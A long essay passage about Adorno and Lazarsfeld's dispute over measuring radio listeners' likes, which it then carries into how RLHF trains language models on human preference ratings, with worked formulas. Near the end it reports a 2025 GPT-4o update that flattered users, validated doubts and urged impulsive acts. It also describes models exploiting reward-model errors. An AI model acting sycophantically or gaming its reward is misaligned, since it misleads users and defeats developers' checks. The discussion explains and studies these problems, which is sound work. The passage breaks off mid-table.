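But someone could test the revenge theory by showing the same audience clothes from a country whose fashions nobody had ever pressed on them. If people laughed just as much, revenge would be a poor explanation, and they would probably be laughing because the clothes looked unfamiliar. The theory can therefore be shown to be wrong, as long as whoever proposes it says in advance what would count against it.

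Lazarsfeld had the right argument for this in the same essay, though he aimed it at businessmen who valued a good guess over a survey. He wrote that honest speculation usually leads to several conclusions that can't all be true, and that only an empirical study can decide between them. His example was voters who make up their minds during a campaign. Researchers could predict their votes and those of loyal party supporters from much the same characteristics, even though most people would find it obvious that different things influence the two groups.

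The same reasoning applies to much of what Adorno wrote about listeners. Reifová argues that the staff couldn't turn his claims into measurable variables, so Suchman ran an ordinary survey of classical music listeners alongside Adorno's work. But she finds that Suchman's results confirmed some of what Adorno had only asserted, and that the two men's main conclusions did not differ much. A survey that could confirm those claims could also have refuted them, so at least some of Adorno's claims must have been measurable.

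A refutation might not have changed Adorno's mind. *Current of Music* points out that he finished the memorandum too soon after his arrival to have based it on much experience of America, and that he had brought most of the ideas with him. His theory of society would have survived one failed prediction about violins or weeping musicians. This is true of most broad theories, and it isn't a good reason to give them up. But a theory should lose some credibility each time a prediction fails, and Adorno never said how many failures would be too many.

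In the 1940s Adorno worked with psychologists in Berkeley on *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), which used attitude scales to measure a tendency toward fascism. Lazarsfeld thought the idea behind the book was at least as speculative as those Adorno had brought to the radio project. This left him with an uncomfortable feeling that he had been too busy with the rest of the radio project to give Adorno the help he needed.

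### Could Lazarsfeld have found a taste that radio had formed?

Lazarsfeld's methods also had a weakness. To measure an effect, a researcher usually compares people who have been through something with people who haven't, or the same people before and after. This works well for one program or campaign, but badly for radio as a whole once almost everybody has a set.

Suppose that before radio, 30% of people liked songs on the standard pattern. Twenty years later, 60% of frequent listeners like them. People who seldom listen still hear the same songs in cinemas, at dances and from their neighbors, so 55% of them like the songs too. A survey finds a difference of 5 percentage points between the two groups, and the researcher reports that radio has only a slight effect on taste. The real change since before radio is 25 or 30 points. Interviewing the same people again six months later wouldn't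 reveal it, because their tastes have already settled.

Lazarsfeld understood this well. In 1939 he told the Rockefeller Foundation that judging radio's effect on society so soon was risky, and asked it to imagine a scholar studying the effects of printing in 1500. As Lazarsfeld retold it, the scholar finds that printed books are too expensive to compete with the monks who copy them by hand. Hardly anyone can read, and the only subject that matters is religion, which people get from the pulpit. After careful research, the scholar concludes that printing will have no influence on society.

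He and the sociologist Elihu Katz made a similar admission in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of how people in an Illinois town formed their opinions. They warned readers, mainly in footnotes, that short campaigns reveal little about the media's long-term effects. Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, quotes these warnings but thinks they made little difference. Researchers went on looking for small, quick changes in individuals because they could measure those, and many concluded that the media weren't very powerful. Gitlin objects that they took the commercial broadcasting system for granted and never asked what its existence had changed.

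Lazarsfeld's position was oddly like Adorno's, because both started from an assumption that their usual studies couldn't test. Adorno assumed that the system was doing harm, and administrative researchers like Lazarsfeld assumed that it would continue.

Lazarsfeld also worried about the project's dependence on the radio industry. In a lecture from around 1941, he wondered at what point a company would find a conclusion too harsh and stop supplying data. He turned down Harvard political scientist Carl Friedrich's study of the relations between Congress, the broadcasting regulator and the industry, saying at the time that its evidence was too anecdotal. He later called it a fine piece of work and suspected that his motives had been more complicated, since he was responsible for a new institution. His objection to the evidence may have been sincere, but it also kept an awkward subject out of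 the project.

In his 1941 essay, Lazarsfeld wrote that researchers, however good their methods, can study only the effects of programs that somebody distributes. He thought the most important thing critical research could add was to ask which ideas never reach the public because they wouldn't interest enough people, wouldn't make enough money or don't fit a familiar format.

Lazarsfeld made his most direct concession in a letter to Robert Lynd of September 17, 1940, which Schmidt quotes. When discussing radio's unintended effects on people, he wrote that "here really the whole Adorno aspect would have to come in". He thought radio avoided any real controversy and encouraged respect for authority by constantly praising the biggest bandleader and the best soap. He also thought it made leisure poorer by "forcing us to take what we get instead of getting what we want".

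Lazarsfeld had already argued in print that radio reinforces conservative values, and he referred Lynd, a left-wing friend, to the chapter of *Radio and the Printed Page* (1940) where he did so. But he offered Lynd no figures, so on this subject he was speculating much as Adorno did. He also conceded less than it may seem, because his complaint that people don't get what they want assumed that they want something else, which a better survey might identify. Adorno thought that the industry had shaped people's wants too, in which case a survey would only confirm that they were content.

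Researchers could have taken Lazarsfeld's methods further by comparing towns that got good radio reception early with similar towns that got it late. By 1939 that chance had nearly gone, because the few families still without a set probably differed from the rest in other ways, such as income. Adorno could describe what he thought radio had done to people's listening, but he too had no way to separate radio's effects from those of records, films or jobs.

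### Who may overrule the listener?

If people's likes aren't good evidence about music, somebody else has to judge it, and Adorno's critics suspect that he wanted to be the judge. Reifová uses the Italian writer Umberto Eco's distinction between skeptics, who think culture belongs in the hands of a few, and optimists, who hope the media will bring it to everyone. She places Adorno firmly among the skeptics and Lazarsfeld among the optimists.

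*Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* quotes Adorno as writing that researchers must try to understand listeners "better than they understand themselves". He accepted that this conflicted with giving people what they want. He argued that music wasn't just a matter of personal feeling, because questions about its technique and structure have right and wrong answers.

Adorno could have replied that Lazarsfeld also overruled listeners. In his more idealistic kind of administrative research, Lazarsfeld asked how to bring good music to as many people as possible. Anyone who asks that has already decided which music is good, and not by counting likes, since most listeners preferred dance bands. Adorno objected that "good" might mean only what educated people had agreed to admire. On this point he was arguably less snobbish than the people who wanted to broadcast Beethoven to rural listeners.

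*Current of Music* supports this defense. Many people on the American left in the 1930s wanted everyone to have the classical music that only the rich had been able to hear. Adorno didn't join them. He had just watched Germany's educated middle class, which prized its culture, go along with the Nazis, and he no longer believed that a love of great composers made anyone better. He complained that radio turned Beethoven and dance music alike into merchandise.

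This answers the charge that Adorno wanted to force the classics on the masses, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of elitism. He still thought he could tell whether other people's musical experiences were real or false. A trained musician can correct a listener who calls a hit song original by showing that it uses the same chords as another hit, but can't show in the same way that the listener didn't enjoy the song or shouldn't have.

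Button presses are poor evidence of musical quality, but they at least limit what an overconfident expert can do. Even *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, which defends Adorno at length, accepts that he misjudged some things about jazz and film. If a broadcaster had let him choose the programs in 1940, it would presumably have played much less jazz, and listeners would have had no way to correct him.

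Adorno could also reply that publishers and sponsors were already overruling listeners by deciding what they could hear. That is a good argument for offering people more kinds of music, but not for having a philosopher decide instead, which Adorno doesn't seem to have asked for.

Adorno tried persuasion instead. He once explained a movement of Schubert's B minor symphony to a small group of radio listeners, and one of them told him that he had been convincing but would have been easier to believe in a Schubert costume and mask. Adorno took this as a sign that people trusted a person's authority more than reasons they could check in the music. In about 1939, New York's city station also planned to have him introduce modern music on Sunday afternoons, when it had its largest audience, but it carried out only part of the plan. A radio lecturer can tell listeners that they are missing something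 in the music, and they remain free to disagree and switch him off.

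## Why was Adorno's music study stopped?

Adorno's music study ended in early 1940 because John Marshall refused to spend any more Rockefeller money on it. Lazarsfeld argued against the decision and was still asking for money for Adorno in the summer of 1941. Historians have variously blamed the radio industry, a clash over research methods, Adorno's behavior and the quality of his work.

### The talk of October 1939

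The whole project was in trouble by the spring of 1939. The University of Newark had gone bankrupt, so Lazarsfeld had moved his staff to Manhattan. Nine outside reviewers, including some from NBC and CBS, judged the first eighteen months mostly favorably, but the foundation granted only $17,500 for another six months. According to Fleck, it also told Lazarsfeld to start nothing new and to write up what he had. He finished the typescript of *Radio and the Printed Page* after weeks of working almost day and night. He had also promised Marshall a book by Adorno called "Music on the Air", which never appeared.

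Adorno explained the principles behind his research to staff and outside guests at a seminar on October 26, 1939. Fleck found this date in the archives for the talk, which The Kenyon Review later printed. Pooley writes that network officials attended and that the presentation was a disaster, but Fleck found no record of the guests and is certain only that Marshall was there.

Adorno used the talk to introduce the term "administrative research", which he applied to most of what his colleagues did. He distinguished an exploitive kind from a benevolent kind, such as research on how to bring good music to more people. He himself wanted to find out what radio music did in society, and he began with what he called axioms. The first was that people live in a society of commodities. He added that capital was becoming more concentrated and goods more standardized, that pressure to think alike would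 grow as society struggled to preserve itself, and that society's conflicts were getting worse. Pooley quotes his bluntest claim, that radio music served "to keep dormant critical analyses by listeners" of their social position.

Adorno called these statements axioms, implying that no study of listeners could overturn them. This must have displeased researchers whose job was to study listeners. He was also more conciliatory than usual, though, saying that his approach and administrative research were opposed in principle but could supplement each other when both dealt with actual material.

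The first reaction to this talk at the foundation was friendly. Marshall's superior, David Stevens, wrote "well worth reading" on the title page of the typescript, and the music study stayed in Lazarsfeld's plans for months. Pooley's view that the talk was the event that led to Adorno's removal therefore seems too simple.

### Marshall says no

In December Lazarsfeld asked the foundation to pay for a book on the music study, which Adorno would finish between March and October 1940 with help from George Simpson. On December 27 he sent Marshall a three-page letter. He enclosed Adorno's plan for a study of likes and dislikes in popular music, a revised version of the talk and the critique of the *NBC Music Appreciation Hour*. He also promised an essay with "detailed, positive suggestions" for music programs. Lazarsfeld admitted that Adorno's approach was unorthodox, but wrote that the project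 would have failed in its major task if it never attempted a social critique.

Marshall collected other opinions. The anthropologist Geoffrey Gorer and Charles Siepmann, a former director of talks at the BBC, had some criticisms but recommended continuing the study. People from the radio stations and the music world opposed it, and Marshall sided with them.

In a long memo, Marshall accepted that Adorno was original but doubted that he could get his ideas onto paper without a competent co-author. He thought Adorno was so absorbed in finding deficiencies in broadcast music that he might not have any "drive to find ways of remedying them". In a diary passage from early 1940, quoted by Pooley, Marshall expected Adorno's work to put the industry "definitely on the defensive", so that broadcasters would excuse their faults instead of correcting them.

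Marshall gave Lazarsfeld the news in person and left it to him to tell Adorno. Lazarsfeld objected, then asked for a personal grant so that Adorno could at least finish his work elsewhere. Marshall refused this too, on the grounds that Adorno now had a full-time job at Horkheimer's institute and that a break to think things over would do him good.

*Current of Music* places Marshall's refusal within days of the announcement that the advertising industry would honor Lazarsfeld on February 15, 1940, for bringing commercial and academic researchers together. WNYC, New York's city station, reports that a week after the ceremony it broadcast a concert of new music by Schoenberg, Eisler, Zemlinsky and Krenek, which Adorno organized and introduced. He had written to his parents to give them the wavelength and remind them to tune in ten minutes early.

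In March Lazarsfeld reported to Marshall that the station had offered Adorno half an hour every Sunday. He supposed that this was the "direct application of our work" Marshall wanted. The argument was good, since a critic with no interest in remedies would be unlikely to volunteer to teach the public about music, but Marshall didn't reconsider.

### Publications, second thoughts and California

Adorno published more from the study after he lost the funding than before. "The Radio Symphony" appeared in *Radio Research 1941*, where the note on contributors still credited him with having led the music research. Lazarsfeld also helped edit the issue of the institute's journal that carried both Adorno's "On Popular Music" and his own "Administrative and Critical Communications Research". The two men probably would not have cooperated in this way if they had broken with each other.

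American critics liked some of Adorno's work. Winthrop Sargeant, an editor at *Time* whose book on jazz Adorno had reviewed, sent him a friendly letter. The composer Virgil Thomson printed excerpts from *On Popular Music* in his *New York Herald Tribune* column and recommended the essay to anyone interested in music. Lazarsfeld forwarded the praise to Marshall and asked again for a grant.

Marshall met Adorno at the end of June 1941 and came away "rather unhappy" about his earlier decision. He wrote in a memo that Adorno's work had "substantial value" and that Adorno clearly had something to say about music's social position in America. He telephoned music experts and publishers on Adorno's behalf, suggested that Lazarsfeld try the Carnegie Corporation, and wanted to keep open the possibility of a small Rockefeller grant.

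Pooley makes Marshall seem harsher by quoting him, apparently from early 1940, as saying that Adorno must abandon the radio studies because they "do not come within" the institute's program. Fleck quotes almost the same words from the June 1941 memo, but there Marshall was explaining that the institute would not pay for the studies, so Adorno couldn't finish them unless somebody else did. Fleck quotes the longer passage, so his version is probably the better guide to what Marshall meant.

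Nobody provided the money to continue the music study. Horkheimer had moved to California in April 1941, and Adorno was eager to work with him on the philosophical book they had planned for years. Adorno left for Los Angeles that November.

Marshall had put the manuscripts he received into the foundation's archives, in case someone wanted to develop them. Adorno kept several thousand pages of his own and hoped to turn most of the research into a book, but several American editors rejected it. The pages ended up in his archive in Frankfurt, and Suhrkamp published Hullot-Kentor's edition in 2006.

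### The networks and their data

Pooley argues that the study was stopped because Marshall and Lazarsfeld considered the industry's cooperation, and the data that came with it, too important to risk. The strongest evidence is that Marshall himself worried about putting broadcasters on the defensive. He also recalled much later that he had made his decision after talking to representatives of the music business. Fleck, who disagrees with Pooley on other points, knows of no other Rockefeller project that mixed researchers, foundation officers and industry people so closely.

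James Rorty lost his pay after he kept interviewing radio commentators instead of studying their listeners. He is a useful comparison because he shared none of Adorno's philosophy. He wrote clear, aggressive prose, had no theory of listening, and did not object to counting likes. In September 1939 Lazarsfeld told him that his material had been of no value to the project, then softened this by calling Rorty's chapter "very interesting", but admitted that it had no relation to the project's general line.

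Rorty also ghostwrote an article on radio propaganda for Hadley Cantril, the project's associate director. Cantril found even a toned-down version too critical and asked for it to appear under the name of a scholar who wasn't "trying to get another $67,000 out of the Rockefeller Foundation". This is clearer evidence of self-censorship than anything in Adorno's case, because Cantril admitted his motive.

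But Lazarsfeld got rid of Rorty himself, while Marshall dropped Adorno over Lazarsfeld's objections. In a November 1938 memo to his co-directors, Lazarsfeld had compared the two men, writing that Adorno contributed original ideas, attended the seminar and spent most of his day on the project, whereas Rorty kept away from everyone. So Rorty's case shows that studying the broadcasters could get a researcher into trouble, but not that this was the only reason Adorno was dropped.

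The project was also inconsistent in applying its ban on studying the industry. In 1939, as Pooley points out, Lazarsfeld accepted money from a group of newspapers that owned radio stations to study how ownership was related to radio news. He also published MacDougald's study of how song publishers created hits, which was research on production. These exceptions fit Pooley's explanation quite well, because the newspapers were paying for the research and the project didn't depend on song publishers for its listener data.

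Adorno probably would not have lost his grant for left-wing politics alone. From 1940 to 1942 the foundation paid for a film music project by Hanns Eisler, a Marxist composer and fellow refugee, as Tobias describes. This is evidence that the foundation was not purging Marxists. But Eisler was writing new scores for existing films, which threatened nobody at CBS, so his case leaves Pooley's argument mostly intact.

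### Adorno's part in it

Marshall had a personal reason to dislike Adorno. In 1973 he told the sociologist David Morrison that Adorno had said, in front of others, that the radio project was "at the whim of a young ignoramus". Fleck concludes that Adorno lost his salary because he was arrogant toward the foundation's officers and other New Yorkers. The insult very likely hurt Adorno's chances, but Marshall was recalling it more than thirty years later, and he would not have telephoned publishers for Adorno in 1941 if he had deeply resented him.

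The historian Josh Shepperd offers a different explanation in Money on the Left's *Adorno, Lazarsfeld and the Birth of Public Broadcasting with Josh Shepperd* (2022). He thinks the project brought Adorno over to help make the case for noncommercial radio, and fired him when he insisted that research which sorted listeners into categories couldn't support that cause. Adorno did object to the categories. But Shepperd's account is hard to reconcile with Adorno's pride in broadcasting on WNYC, a noncommercial station owned by the city, or with the fact that Marshall ended his funding against the project director's wishes.

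Hullot-Kentor, who edited *Current of Music* and admires much of it, blames the work's "own deficiencies" at least as much as ill will or bad luck. After two and a half years, Adorno had no final report. Even Lazarsfeld lost patience at times. He had warned Adorno that publishing the first long memorandum would endanger the project's renewal, and in the letter that ended their work together he complained that Adorno had given him "a black eye".

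A finished book might have helped Adorno's study, but only if broadcasters could use it. The essays Marshall received were substantial, and the one on the *Music Appreciation Hour* examined an actual program in detail. But it also attacked that program, which was NBC's most respected educational broadcast, so finishing the essay did not help Adorno with the industry.

### How much did measurement matter?

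Morrison argues that the music study was stopped because Adorno and Lazarsfeld had incompatible ideas of research. Both men remembered it much the same way in the 1960s, and there is good evidence that the difference was real. In *How can we tell it to the children?*, Kettler and Wheatland describe a meeting at Horkheimer's institute in January 1941 about how to present its methods to American foundations. Adorno insisted that American social scientists were too attached to testing hypotheses to understand real theory. When he summed up the institute's position, his colleague Franz Neumann called it "a vicious circle for an American". The institute then asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study of Nazi Germany, a subject unrelated to radio networks, and the foundation refused.

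But incompatible ideas didn't force the music study to end when it did. Fleck thinks both men misremembered this, because in 1940 Adorno would gladly have put aside his objections and stayed. He could work with likes when he had to. A short 1940 article in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, on three types of "like" reactions to popular songs, reported experiments carried out under Adorno's supervision by Gerhart Wiebe, with whom he got on so badly.

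Marshall's change of mind is even harder to explain as a dispute about measurement. By June 1941, well-known critics had praised Adorno and Marshall had talked to him face to face, but Adorno was no more respectful of listeners' likes than before. He had just published his harshest account of where those likes came from.

The disagreement over likes therefore mattered mostly indirectly. A researcher who accepted likes as evidence could tell NBC which programs to improve, while Adorno told NBC that its best program was harmful and that its listeners' gratitude proved nothing. Marshall wanted the networks to cooperate, so he had little use for that message, however well Adorno supported it. Adorno's rudeness and his missing book then made it easier to refuse him. Money and the politics of keeping the networks friendly probably mattered most, followed by Adorno's manners, and the theory of measurement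 mattered considerably less.

The decision left the original question unanswered. Lazarsfeld had told Marshall in December 1939 that the staff had done some experiments on likes and dislikes in popular music, but *On Popular Music* included none of them.

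## How do human preference ratings train an AI model?

Adorno and Lazarsfeld's question came up again when AI companies began training their models on people's preferences. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes text by predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns this from a huge amount of existing writing, so it gets good at continuing a text but not necessarily at helping anyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories.

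Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on the fact that most people can say which of two stories they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. People compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From backflips to chatbots

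RLHF in its modern form started with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it was unclear how to define a good backflip in code. So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors in their experiments took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

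The reward model did most of the judging, because people saw less than 1% of what the robot tried. To score a clip, it gave each moment a number and added the numbers up. Adorno objected to this kind of sum in music, and Christiano and colleagues note that their formula can be read as assuming that people don't care when things happen within a clip. That assumption probably does little harm in two seconds of robot video. Christiano and colleagues also found that comparing clips taught the reward model much more than comparing single instants, so some context helped even in clips this short.

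Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. The reward model learned from these.
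3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything in this step.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This result is slightly circular because the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data. The wartime radio opening had a similar problem, since only the buttons could confirm that it had improved. But a separate group who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. A test of truthfulness gives better evidence, because it didn't measure which answers people liked. On that test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

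### Turning choices into a score

The reward model gives every answer a number, called its reward. To connect rewards with people's choices, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1:

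| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance that a person prefers A |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, so it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If a contractor picks A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the contractor picks B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the algorithm adjusts the model to narrow the gap between the two rewards. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, a gap of about 1 gives the smallest total penalty.

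Only differences matter in this formula, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as rewards of 2 and 1. Zero was supposed to mean indifference on the program analyzer, but a reward of zero means nothing until somebody chooses a reference point. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. A comparison also can't show that both answers are bad. The chosen answer may only be less incorrect than the other one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

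In one experiment, InstructGPT's reward model correctly predicted contractors' choices 72% of the time if it had learned from their rankings, and 70% of the time if it hadn't. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the model probably couldn't have scored much higher.

### Staying close to the starting point

A reward model learns from the answers people have compared, so its scores are less trustworthy for answers that look very different. If the language model could chase the reward without limit, it might find strange answers that score well and that nobody would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had after the first step:

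adjusted score = reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The two probabilities are the new and old models' chances of writing this exact answer, and β sets how large the penalty is for drifting from the old model. Suppose β is 0.1. One answer has a reward of 2.0, and the new model is 20 times as likely to write it as the old one was. The penalty is 0.1 × ln(20), or 0.3, which leaves 1.7. Another answer has a reward of 2.2, but the new model is 10,000 times as likely to write it. Its penalty is 0.92, which leaves 1.28, so the first answer scores higher. If β were 0.02, the second would score higher, at 2.02 to 1.94.

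The penalty limits how far training can move the model from its original behavior, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. The model can still learn bad habits, such as flattery, if people rate them highly.

### One score for two groups

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favor other content.

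If 80 out of 100 choices favor the other content over the grant information, the other content gets a reward about 1.39 higher, because ln(80/20) is about 1.39. The reward gap would be the same if all 100 students had similar needs and each picked the other content four times out of five. Suppose that leaving out the grant information gives each high-income student 1 point of benefit and takes 10 points from each low-income student. The 80 high-income students then gain 80 points in total, and the 20 low-income students lose 200. The comparisons can't show this, because each choice counts the same no matter how much the student gains or loses.

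An even split is just as misleading, because if half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, both get the same reward, as they would if nobody cared. The program analyzer's average score had the same problem, but researchers could check the tape to see how individual listeners had responded. Most InstructGPT comparisons had no record of disagreement, because only one contractor judged each.

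The result can be odder with more than two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the usual training method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 100 people compare three replies to someone who has shared a poem. Sixty like blunt criticism best, then tactful criticism, then pure praise. The other forty like tactful criticism best, then praise, then bluntness.

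| Reply | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to tactful | Preferred to praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tactful | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Praise | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The tactful reply gets the highest reward, although 60 people prefer the blunt one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the winner depends partly on which other answers the developers happened to include. If they had left out the praise, which nobody ranked first, the blunt reply would have won by 60 to 40.

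Raters could also cheat. If the sixty pretended to like praise better than tact, the tactful reply's average would drop to 40 and the blunt one would win. Contractors who rate thousands of unrelated answers have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. When they tried this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for avoiding harm, the method detected the conflict between them. Developers can use it to spot disagreement among people, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

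### What human ratings still do in 2026

In 2022, people's rankings supplied the whole reward for InstructGPT. Developers now have at least three other sources.

The first is AI feedback, in which another AI model compares the answers. Anthropic used an early version called Constitutional AI, where the judging model follows a written list of principles. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default. He estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while an AI judge costs less than a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but can build the judge's biases into the data, such as a tendency to favor its own writing.

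Developers can also use automatic checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how these work mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Whether the answer is right doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though developers may still want to reward clarity or brevity.

The third source is a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic formula, which multiplies the score on each criterion by a weight and adds up the results. A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for telling the person to seek urgent care, 3 for the correct dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that gets everything right except the dose scores 7. A developer can see why it lost points, which a single reward doesn't show. But a person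 or another model has to choose and weight the criteria, and an AI judge usually decides whether the answer meets them.

AI companies still use human ratings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two main kinds of feedback for tasks without automatic checks. Anthropic's June 2026 report on the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It doesn't say how much their choices count. Lambert says that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that later research favors sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. He also says that no study has worked out the best balance of human and AI feedback across all subjects, and that the mix used for the latest models is unknown.

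Human ratings are now one source of feedback among several, and probably matter most where there is no right answer, such as the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem. These are also the cases most like judging music. Using an AI judge instead of people may not remove human influence, since the judge has often been trained in a similar way.

### A producer and an optimizer

InstructGPT is the best case to compare with the program analyzer, because OpenAI described its procedure in unusual detail:

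| | Program analyzer | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates? | Groups of ten people who resemble the program's likely audience | About 40 paid contractors, chosen with a screening test |
| What do they rate? | Each moment of a program while it plays | Complete answers, ranked against each other |
| Does anyone collect reasons? | Yes, in an interview afterward | Only as ratings on set questions, which the reward model doesn't learn from |
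| Who acts on the result? | A producer, who can ignore it | An algorithm, which changes the model to raise the score |

The analyzer's listeners reported their own likes, while OpenAI's contractors had to work out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The contractors followed OpenAI's instructions, and its researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about something, or have authority to decide as the public's representatives. The listeners provided evidence of what an audience would like. OpenAI chose its contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, so they mostly extended the researchers' judgment, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that trains raters to apply its standards can't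 use their ratings as independent evidence of what the public wants.

Ordinary users are more like the radio listeners. Many chatbots let them press thumbs up or thumbs down, or occasionally choose between two answers. According to Lambert's textbook, some companies train on this data, while others only use it to compare models.

Rating whole answers avoids much of Adorno's objection to scoring single moments, because a contractor can see how the beginning of an answer leads to the end. The problem returns in longer conversations, where, according to Lambert, people normally rate only the last reply, so a model could learn to give replies that are attractive individually but make a poor conversation together.

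The analyzer team had an advantage in learning people's reasons, because they could ask listeners why they had pressed a button. In an early Anthropic interface, raters could add notes and mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they had chosen. Some methods do train on written criticism, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers don't use them much.

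The biggest difference is who acts on the result. A radio producer in 1940 who saw that listeners disliked a character could still keep her because the plot needed her, and the producers who cut the hymns from their serial chose to do so. The algorithm that trained InstructGPT changed the model automatically to raise the adjusted score, including on answers that no person had seen. People still chose the prompts, set β and tested the finished model, so they could reject a bad result. But they didn't review each change, so a mistake in the reward model could affect thousands of answers before anyone noticed.

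### Has anyone compared them before?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the program analyzer with RLHF, or applied Adorno's dispute with Lazarsfeld to AI ratings, though an obscure article could easily exist. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces RLHF to philosophy, economics and control theory, and notes that AI raters use a version of the survey scale that Rensis Likert introduced in 1932. The program analyzer would fit into this history, since it came a few years after Likert's scale and well before Bradley and Terry's formula.

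*Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) applies the theory of the "culture industry", which Adorno developed with Horkheimer, to image generators. It suggests that the two might have seen AI art as a product of mass culture that threatens high art. This criticism is of the pictures, not the ratings, although Lambert notes that image companies also train their models on which picture users select.

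The closest work comes from people who treat RLHF as a survey. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, 2026) argue that it combines survey research with content moderation, because it collects opinions and also decides what a model may say. They find that it falls short of established survey standards, including those for whether questions measure what they are supposed to and which population the raters represent. Lazarsfeld would probably have made the same complaint. He and Stanton at least tried to recruit people who resembled a program's audience, while Ouyang and colleagues say that their contractors don't represent everyone who will use the model.

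Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, come closer to Adorno by asking whether ratings are preferences at all. They start from Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Raters may likewise invent an opinion because the task requires one. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the removed raters may still have had opinions and differed from the rest in other ways.

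Ghafouri and colleagues test whether preferences are genuine by checking whether people give the same answer later, give it when the wording changes, and act on it. These tests should identify raters who are guessing, but they would miss the problem that worried Adorno. Someone who had heard "Night and Day" two hundred times on the radio would probably say every time that they liked it, however the question was phrased, and might well buy the sheet music.

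## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Within three days the company could see a problem. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

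### Thumbs up for flattery

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement in separate tests, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the users' ratings had probably made this worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

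A simple example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest review 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives the honest review 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the thumbs get:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest review | Flattering review |
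|---|---|---|
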